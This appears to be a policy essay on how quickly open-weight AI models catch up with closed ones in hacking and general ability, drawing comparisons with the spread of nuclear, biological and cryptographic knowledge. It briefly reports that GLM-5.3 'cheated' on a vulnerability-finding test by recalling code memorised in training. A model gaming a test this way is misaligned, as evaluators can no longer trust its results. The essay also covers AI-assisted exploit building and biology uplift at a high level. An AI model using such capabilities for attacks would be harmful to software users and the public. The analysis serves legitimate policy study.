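GLM-5.3 is further behind on other tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI, on which GLM-5.3 is about level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated attacks, each with stages that depended on earlier ones. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models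 with GPT-5.2, in December 2025.

The delay can differ between general ability and hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to GPT-5.2 overall, but to the more recent Opus 4.6 at hacking. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
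| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Irregular, multistage attacks | GLM-5.3 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | best open models, 2026 | 4 months on average |

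The lag tends to be longer on long, connected jobs than on short tasks. GLM-5.3 may also look closest to the frontier in the skills Z.ai worked on. The company trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The measured gap also depends on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Questions from a public test may end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intends it. Irregular found a related effect when it hid flaws in well-known open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 percent of the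 successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on a version of the code it remembered from training. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it isn't clear how much memory distorts the comparison between open and closed models.

It is unclear whether the lag has recently been growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk since 2025. On Epoch AI's general index, it has changed little from an earlier estimate of three months. The LessWrong post found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1. Over a longer period, the lag has clearly fallen. On four tests combined by the research firm SemiAnalysis, open models took until July 2024 to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had launched in March 2023. DeepSeek V3 then matched GPT-4o within about seven months.

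On any of the 2026 figures, a developer with a frontier model would have time for a few weeks of testing before an open rival is likely to catch up. Every estimate in the table is shorter than a year. But the lag between closed and open models doesn't apply to a company like Z.ai, whose model is behind the closed frontier but ahead of other open models. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private, the public would have had to wait for another open-weight developer to reach the same level, and Kimi K3's failure on all 41 tasks suggests that this could have taken more than a few weeks.

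### How much harm followed

On October 6 Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, said that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos Preview and that more than a month later there was little public evidence that much had changed. He was replying to people who had expected a public model with these abilities to be a catastrophe, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos's own weights had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but that this would have been an acceleration of an existing problem.

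Lambert argues in part that downloading a capable model doesn't make someone a capable attacker. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Lambert had already argued that the weights are of limited use without the computing power and tools to run them well. An attacker who has found a flaw still has to reach a victim and get past other defenses. Blanco also cites Lambert's point that the attacks publicly linked to AI have mostly involved closed models.

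The lack of known harm in September doesn't show that an April leak would have been harmless, because defenders had a head start by then. When GLM-5.3 came out, they had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months and, according to Anthropic, had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A month is also a short time to look for harm, and, as Blanco notes, an attack can happen without anyone linking it to a particular model.

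Later in October, so many critical vulnerabilities became public, including one in the software-development platform GitLab, that people started calling the month "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted being nervous about it and doubted that "fine" had been the right word. These events are poor evidence on either side, because they don't show which model an attacker used, if any. A public warning about a flaw often means that a defender found it, and cryptocurrency companies were suffering large thefts long before GLM-5.3.

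The clearest later evidence comes from an experiment on Firefox security fixes. When Firefox's makers fix a flaw, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. In a report of October 29, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. One attack was a web page that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it.

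Lambert uses this example to show that an attack takes many steps, since the attacker still has to get people to visit the page. But criminals lure people to web pages every day, so this step is unlikely to stop many of them. Irregular's results also suggest that GLM-5.3 can sometimes handle later steps, such as moving from one machine in a network to another. Lambert is probably right that GLM-5.3 did not cause a sudden collapse, but whether it has made ordinary attacks more common is still unknown.

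### How rivals catch up

A rival can develop the same capability independently. *GLM-5.3*, another article in Lambert's newsletter, gives Z.ai's own skill as the simplest explanation for its progress. The company dates from 2019 and its GLM series from 2021, so it has been working on one line of models for longer than almost anyone in the industry. A model can also learn hacking by trial and error. A program can check whether an attack worked, so the developer doesn't need a stronger model to provide the answers.

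Catching up also gets cheaper. Better chips and training methods let a later developer reach the same level with less money, and published research helps it avoid some failed experiments. The GLM models offer only indirect evidence of this, because a model that is cheap to run may still have been expensive to train. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the closed models it rivalled, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and the Interconnects article notes that GLM-5.3 is small for its ability.

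The most disputed route is distillation from a rival's answers. According to a summary of the same Axios story, researchers suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The White House accused foreign companies of doing this on a large scale. Its memorandum of April 23, 2026 said that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

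Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the hacking skill of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Lebovic's argument doesn't depend on whether Z.ai copied, because a company can train on a rival's answers and still add a good deal of its own.

The longer lag on secret benchmarks fits the White House's account, though preparing for public tests would have the same effect. GLM-5.3's discovery of previously unknown browser flaws is harder to explain as imitation. Z.ai also had little opportunity to copy Mythos Preview directly, because Anthropic had given the model only to selected defenders. Z.ai could have learned from other hosted models, and distillation may well have given GLM-5.3 a better starting point. But Z.ai's own training on hacking tasks seems a more likely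 source of the sudden improvement in building exploits.

It matters how much distillation contributes because a host can do more about it than about any other route. If rivals depended on it, a host could lengthen the lag by limiting access and closing the accounts of customers who collect answers in bulk. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview very strictly, and an open model still came close in under five months, near the short end of the lag AISI had measured for earlier, more widely available models. This is only one case, and the lag might have been even shorter without the limits, but it suggests that restricting access adds months at most.

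Theft of the weights could remove the lag. A thief would get the finished model, possibly before its developer had announced it, without needing the skill or money to train one. Nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025, and GLM-5.3 doesn't look like a stolen copy of Mythos 5, since an exact copy would have matched it at exploiting flaws as well as at finding them. But measurements of the lag would miss most thefts, because they compare public models, and a state that stole a model for its own hackers would have little reason to publish it.

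## What does the spread of nuclear knowledge show?

The open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly matched a closed model's most dangerous skill in less than five months. Nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly, and only nine countries have them more than eighty years after the United States exploded the first atomic bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons about governing other powerful technologies from the years 1944 to 1951. How much of the nuclear record applies to model weights depends on what slowed the bomb's spread, and secrecy was only a small part of what slowed it.

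### The order of events

The United States built the atomic bomb, published an account of it, and only then proposed to control it. It tested the first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. On August 12, three days after Nagasaki, it released an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report described the secret laboratories and factories and explained the basic physics, according to the Nuclear Museum. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) says that American officials wanted an informed public debate and hoped to prevent lurid speculation, though the British government was alarmed.

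By then secrecy had already failed to keep details of the bomb from the Soviet Union. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch and detailed description of the bomb that the Americans tested a month later.

Five consultants to the State Department, including Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, wrote the first detailed plan for international control in March 1946. Historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two men who led the work. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) assumed that other countries would learn how to build a bomb whatever the United States did. A covering letter from Dean Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing the facts needed to start negotiations might save up to a year for a well-equipped country that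 could otherwise build a bomb in five years.

The consultants therefore wanted to control materials. All known routes to a bomb began with uranium. If atomic energy could come from "clay or iron", they wrote, preventing its misuse would be vastly harder. They proposed an international authority that would run the dangerous activities itself and leave most other research free. They argued that a simple ban backed by inspectors would not work, because peaceful and military programmes look the same through many of their stages. A single plant of one type might need 300 inspectors.

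The plan also ordered its steps carefully. The authority would take control of raw materials first, then industrial production, and finally weapons research. The United States would hand over its knowledge in matching stages. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have most of the plants and all of the bombs on its own soil.

That reassured Americans much more than it did the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added automatic punishment for countries that broke the rules, with no right of veto. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the United States would reduce its arsenal only as controls took effect, while the Soviets wanted the bomb banned before serious negotiations. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. After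 the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the plan's adoption, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes, both countries continued their nuclear weapons programs.

The Carnegie Endowment (2005) points out that Stalin was already close to having a bomb and was unwilling to accept limits. An offer made before the first test might have failed too, since Soviet spies had known about the project since 1941. But after Hiroshima, each government knew exactly what it would be giving up, and each preferred an order of steps that would have left the other exposed in the meantime.

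The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority the consultants had wanted, and it relies on the inspections they thought inadequate. But its inspectors have something physical to count, because they concentrate on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs and that is very hard to make. Governments still classify weapon designs, but fissile material has become the main control point.

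### Whether secrecy held

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the "Nth Country Experiment" to test how much protection secrecy gave. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, later joined by a third, to design a nuclear weapon from published sources alone. They could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' reactions would not give them clues (National Security Archive, 2025). By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that a veteran of the laboratory told them would have worked.

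They were not typical physicists, as the laboratory placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and let them use its computers. They also never built anything. An appendix to their report estimated that the plants for making the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run. The experiment therefore suggests that within twenty years secrecy about design had become a weak barrier, but that the plutonium was still hard to obtain.

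Trying to suppress information could also make things worse. In 1979 the US Department of Energy sued to stop *The Progressive*, a radical magazine, from printing an article that worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions, but the lawsuit failed. MacKenzie writes that it drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses. Gathering such information became a cause for civil libertarians, and a student found a weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library because it had been declassified by mistake.

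The US government later had to withdraw documents it had published itself. After the invasion of Iraq, it set up a website for captured Iraqi documents, which officials had reviewed and cleared. Some covered Saddam Hussein's nuclear research before 1991. In November 2006 *The New York Times* reported that some nuclear experts thought these documents revealed too much about building a bomb. The UN's nuclear agency had also complained, according to *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website* (Cornwell, 2006). The government suspended the whole site that night "pending a review", a spokesman told Fox News (*Iraq Document Web Site Shut After Report*).

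Closing the site prevented new downloads but didn't remove the copies visitors had already saved, and anyone who read the news coverage knew which documents to look for. It isn't clear how much harm the documents could have done. The Federation of American Scientists replied in *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* that the basics had been public for decades and that people had made similar claims about the Smyth Report. Either way, the most useful review took place after publication, when the government could no longer act fully on what it learned.

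### Why so few countries have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. At the end of that decade there were seven at most, counting India, which had tested a device, and Israel, which has never admitted having the bomb. Pakistan and North Korea have since become nuclear powers. South Africa also built a few weapons and then dismantled them.

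Kennedy was describing a danger he hoped to prevent, so the low number doesn't mean that he misjudged it. But despite that low number, the history of the gas centrifuge suggests that technical barriers did not hold. A centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that can separate the kind of uranium useful in weapons from the rest. When the United States tried to make the technology secret again in 1960, the main inventors were already working in Europe. As a result, Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) points out, American scientists needed a security clearance for work that Europeans could do much more freely.

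In the best-known leak, a Pakistani metallurgist named Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a European company's supplier in the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme. He then ran a network that sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network's exposure in 2003 and 2004 stopped the sales, but investigators could not be sure who else had kept copies of the designs.

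Many countries developed centrifuges without Khan's help. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) studied centrifuge programmes in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or restricted materials. Thirteen of the twenty had done so on their own, according to Jenkins in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. The machines have changed little since the 1960s, while ordinary engineering has improved a great deal. Kemp said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

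Kemp thinks running a research programme is still hard. Libya had Khan's equipment but made no progress, which Kemp attributes to its political and bureaucratic institutions. Most of the countries that mastered centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, chose not to build weapons. They had good relations with the United States and faced no pressing threat, and almost all countries eventually joined the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kemp therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why countries seek the bomb and less to what they can buy.

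Supply controls can still be useful, and Jenkins notes that Kemp doesn't claim otherwise. Other governments intercepted some of the equipment that Iraq tried to buy, and Kemp accepts that such obstacles can hinder a badly run programme. Controls may also have given the treaty and security guarantees time to take effect. But if Kemp is right about the centrifuge, there are nine nuclear-armed countries today, rather than Kennedy's 15 or 20, more because some countries chose not to build the bomb than because others were unable to.

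### Could people forget how to build one?

Knowledge can be lost as well as spread. In 1995 MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, both at the University of Edinburgh, challenged the common view that nobody can "uninvent" nuclear weapons. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they learn by practice and can't fully put into words. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a list of instructions, for example. Tacit knowledge can disappear when the people who have it retire or die without training successors, even if the documents survive.

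Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, who insisted that computer programs had not replaced human judgment. They also found that countries struggled to copy a bomb even with good information. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes how Soviet scientists set out to copy the American design that Fuchs had given them. Even with Stalin's full support, the scientists took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent the bomb. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

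MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if every country stopped designing and building nuclear weapons for about two generations, the skill might largely vanish. A country that wanted the bomb again would have the old documents but would have to reinvent much of the tacit knowledge they leave out. This would slow the attempt and give other countries time to notice it.

They raised several objections to their own argument. Later scientists would know that a bomb is possible, and finding that out is a large part of the difficulty of building one. The Soviet programme, for instance, became a top priority only after Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked. Some of the skills would survive in nuclear power stations and conventional weapons work. They also couldn't rule out that somebody with fissile material might take short cuts and build a crude bomb.

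The Soviet delay is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because making plutonium in a country devastated by war was an enormous job. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists money, processing plants and institutions that can manage a large construction project among the things a country needs, so a programme may have been slow because it lacked any one of these. Kemp's centrifuge builders also had to develop the practical skills, but many did so without outside help.

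Uninvention is best understood as slowing a return to the bomb. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of taking apart a system of materials, skills and institutions. Irreversibility is the aim of disarmament and takes continuous work, whereas publishing model weights is irreversible with no further effort.

### How far weights resemble the bomb

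Copying a weights file uses up no scarce ingredient comparable to uranium, so the situation is much like the consultants' imaginary case of atomic energy from clay or iron. The closest equivalent to uranium is computing hardware, which people need to run a model but not to store or share it.

Nuclear programmes are also easier to detect than copies of a model's weights. The reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, took up to 45,000 people to build. US intelligence followed even South Africa's small secret programme in reasonable detail, and in 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that Iraq may have intended as its source of plutonium. This advantage has shrunk because centrifuges are much easier to hide than reactors. Training a leading AI model also takes a large and conspicuous data centre, but the developer finishes training before it releases the weights, and people can then pass copies around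 on hard drives.

Like the Smyth Report, a research paper explaining how to train a model helps a rival but leaves them to do the expensive part. Publishing the weights is more like giving away fissile material, because the expensive part is already done. Unlike fissile material, the weights can also be copied without limit.

The two cases differ even more in how many parties must show restraint. Nuclear restraint depended on a few dozen governments, each with allies to keep and a reputation to protect. Anyone can download published weights, and most users are not in a position to sign treaties and have no diplomatic relations to protect. But few companies can train a frontier model, so an agreement among developers before release would be closer to the nuclear case than any attempt to restrain users afterwards.

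The nuclear comparison fails most completely on tacit knowledge. A model acquires much of its skill by practice, as GLM-5.3 did when Z.ai trained it on hacking tasks, and nobody can write that skill out as instructions. A person would find such knowledge hard to pass on, and it would eventually be lost, but a model stores it in its weights, and anyone can copy it exactly without understanding it. This removes most of the difficulty that MacKenzie and Spinardi described. The user still has to set the model up and do whatever it can't, and a group as badly organised as Libya's programme might still fail. The skill stays in the file, although the model's knowledge of current software goes out of date.

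A developer that keeps its weights private can still reveal that a capability is possible. Every government learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built, and rival developers may have learned something similar about automated hacking from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview.

The nuclear comparison also makes published weights look more dangerous than they are in one important way. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders declared that there could be no adequate military defence against atomic weapons. But defenders can fix software flaws, so the harm from a published hacking model may fall over time.

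Defences take time to build, though, and the United States had more time after 1945 than a developer has after publishing weights. Reading the Smyth Report did not give anyone fissile material, so there was still something to control when governments set up an inspection agency 12 years later and brought a treaty into force 13 years after that. If a model can be used to do harm without any scarce material, the equivalent controls have to be ready before its weights are public.

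## What does the spread of biological knowledge show?

After the physics of the atomic bomb became public, a bomb-maker still needed uranium or plutonium. In biology, the information itself is often the sensitive part. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that information is increasingly a greater security concern than physical samples. A journal cannot take back the genetic sequence of a dangerous toxin once it has printed it, just as a developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them.

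Biologists have sometimes paused before doing an experiment, and sometimes only when the paper was ready to print. In a few cases, most of the debate began after the result was widely known.

### Before the experiment

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They wrote that the pause could end once scientists understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the new organisms from spreading.

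In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA experiments could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The most dangerous experiments would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the research it funded, then loosened them over the following years as the feared accidents didn't happen.

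Scientists seem to have kept to the pause, partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and most of those depended on public money. The hazards turned out to be smaller than many had feared, so there is little reason to think the pause prevented a disaster.

A more recent appeal concerns organisms that nobody can make yet. Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called on researchers not to create "mirror life", organisms built from the opposite forms, because immune systems might fail to recognise them. They thought such an organism was at least a decade away, and some of them had given up their own work towards it. They would reconsider only if compelling evidence emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. That evidence may never emerge, so the pause could be permanent.

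In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss what to do about the appeal, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Much of the disagreement is over which research should stop. Some chemists who work on mirror-image molecules, which might make useful drugs, fear that broad restrictions would block their research too. But giving up mirror organisms would sacrifice little today, since no company sells them and no patients rely on them.

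People can hold back this early only if somebody foresees the danger. In 2001 an Australian team trying to control mouse numbers reported that it had unexpectedly made a mouse virus more dangerous. According to Lewis and colleagues, another group from the same institution replied that anyone could have predicted the result and that the team should not have attempted the work. Lewis and colleagues accept that some hazards come as a surprise, but think scientists could have anticipated others and decided in advance how to handle them.

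### When the results already exist

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. A second team, under Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had reached a similar conclusion through a different experiment. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that journals publish both papers without detailed methods.

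The board reversed itself in March 2012, after the researchers briefed it and clarified their manuscripts. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that May and June. David Relman, a board member and Stanford microbiologist, later blamed part of the trouble on the lack of any way, short of classifying sensitive details, to share them only with the people who needed them (quoted in *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, from the news service of CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre).

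Supporters of publication also had a substantial argument, because bird flu was evolving in the wild and health officials wanted to know which genetic changes to look for. Lewis and colleagues call nature itself one of the "bad actors" here. Secrecy hinders the people watching for a natural pandemic as well as anyone who wants to misuse the virus.

The same advisory board had approved publication of the 1918 influenza virus's reconstruction in 2005, but only at the last moment, after the researchers had spent years publishing parts of its genome. Most of the public debate came afterwards. In 2016, Canadian virologists told a World Health Organization committee that they had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The press reported the work in 2017, and the paper followed in January 2018. A journal could have withheld the details by refusing the paper, but the news that the synthesis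 was possible was already public.

A late attempt at secrecy can make things worse. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute over whether to publish something draws attention to it and reveals to potential attackers which methods experts fear most. The US government had the same problem when it sued *The Progressive* over the magazine's hydrogen bomb article.

### A sequence withheld until there was a defence

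Botulinum toxin, which bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins in case of an attack. In October 2013, a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported finding a new type of the toxin in a sick baby, the first new type in more than 40 years. None of the available antitoxins worked against it in the team's tests.

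The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put gene sequences in a public database, but it let two papers on the discovery, one by Barash and Arnon and one by Dover and colleagues, leave the sequence out. Its editors wrote that the sequence would stay secret until scientists had developed appropriate countermeasures. In *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) knew of no earlier life-science paper published with parts removed over security concerns.

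Someone could meet this condition and others could check that it had been met, but the scientists best placed to meet it didn't have the bacterium. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011 and received it in January 2014, according to an NPR investigation (2014). At a meeting in May 2012, officials from several agencies had asked Arnon for it so that they could test existing treatments and vaccines in development. After the papers came out, Arnon also turned down botulinum specialists in Germany and Wisconsin, so they couldn't check whether the toxin was new.

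The California department told reporters that it had withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies, but later admitted that this was untrue. Because the department is a public body, Arnon worried that anyone could demand the sequence under California's public records law. He told the journal that the team had deleted emails and kept the data off its hard drives.

In December 2014 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in the journal *Genome Announcements*. They had consulted the CDC and knew of unpublished preliminary results suggesting that an existing antitoxin worked. In June 2015 Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin published the full study. They found that the licensed antitoxin blocked the toxin completely, and that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. Maslanka told CIDRAP that the California team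 had used an older antitoxin, which may have been less potent, but called this explanation a guess.

The scientists therefore withheld the sequence for 14 months after the first papers, until there was good reason to believe a defence existed. This is the clearest case of scientists making publication wait for a defence, and they got the order right. But the wait was probably much longer than necessary. The CDC had the bacterium for about 11 months before the sequence came out. If it had received the sample in 2011 and worked at the same speed, it could have had an answer by the end of 2012, well before the California team published, and there might have been no need to withhold the sequence.

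Paul Keim, a former chair of the biosecurity advisory board, praised the journal for warning people about the toxin without printing the sequence. But he thought other laboratories should have had the bacterium sooner, and that the California team could have shared the sequence with them in confidence. Instead, other scientists had to work out the sequence again. Keim suggested giving such data to a neutral third party or setting a date on which it must become public.

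Lewis and colleagues also argue that the secrecy reduced the number of groups that could look for a treatment. Because outsiders could not test the toxin, they could not discover that it was less dangerous than the first papers suggested. One of the journal's reviewers had proposed holding the papers for a year or two, then publishing everything once there was a countermeasure. That would have avoided drawing attention to the fact that something was being kept secret, but it would also have delayed the warning to doctors.

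### A condition that somebody can meet

In these cases, restraint worked best when scientists agreed on it before there was a result to hide and tied it to a condition they could meet. The 1974 pause had both advantages. The bird flu redaction came after the experiments, with no clear test for when it should end, and the board abandoned it after about three months. The botulinum redaction also came late, but it had a clear condition and held until scientists had evidence of a defence. This lesson is tentative because there are so few cases, and the Asilomar scientists had an easier problem than most.

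Just as a biologist can hold back before an experiment, an AI developer can hold back before training, for example by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. Once the model exists, the developer can still set a condition for publishing the weights. The condition should be specific, like "when the standard antitoxin works against it" rather than "when it is safe", so that people know what to test and when to stop waiting.

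The botulinum delay also suggests that the people who can meet the condition need access from the start. This should be easier with AI than with the toxin. Relman complained that biologists had to choose between publishing their findings in full and making them an official secret, but an AI developer can let vaccine researchers or software companies use a hosted model without giving them the weights.

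### From published knowledge to laboratory skill

Much dangerous biological knowledge has been public for decades, but very few people have managed to use it. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge and on teams whose members learn from each other. Secrecy makes this cooperation harder. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to prepare, but its attempts at biological attacks failed.

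Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They point out that thousands of students, some still at school, learn basic laboratory skills every year. They therefore think it unwise to rely on inexperience for protection, since causing harm may not require an expert's judgment.

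The two views are partly compatible. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes mainly from organisations trying to build weapons, which is much harder than completing a student project. But a beginner with an AI model can ask for advice at every step, which a printed paper doesn't allow. Experiments are needed to measure how much this helps.

AI helps a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets where the two were compared. In AISI's *Frontier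 AI Trends Report*, non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan.

The results were much less dramatic when novices had to do the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus, using harmless materials. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

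Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

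The trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The tasks were also easier than a real project in some ways, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials.

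Some of the participants' behaviour fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Lack of hands-on skill was only one obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded, so most appeared to have failed in the hands-on work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded.

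The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect. But the 41 percent may overstate what better advice would achieve, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab.

AISI has reported more worrying results from its internal studies, in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task where they could check for it. Even where the link exists, the reason may be that more determined people both ask more questions and do better work.

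The time a trial takes is also a problem for a developer deciding whether to publish weights. Hong and colleagues started their trial in June 2025 and published the results almost eight months later, in February 2026, which is longer than the lag AISI estimated for hacking skill. A rival may release a similar model while the developer waits for a trial like this, but relying on an older trial means using evidence about weaker models.

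## What does the spread of cryptographic knowledge show?

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret and to prove who sent it. For most of the twentieth century, it was used mainly by armies, diplomats and spies. Between the 1970s and 2000, the US government tried to slow its spread to everyone else, and failed. Most people, including some former officials who had wanted controls, now think it was good that the government failed. This makes encryption an encouraging precedent for supporters of open-weight models, but the record looks worse if it also includes the spread of knowledge about how to break into systems.

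### How encryption became public

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages once had to agree on a secret key first. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. In its best-known form, each person has two keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the owner's private key can unlock it. Three researchers at MIT soon devised a practical version, RSA, and published it in 1978. According to computer scientist Steven Bellovin's SMBlog post *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), RSA's security probably rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, a problem mathematicians have studied for about 350 years.

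Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had invented much the same system in 1973 and kept it secret, which gave them a lead of about four years.

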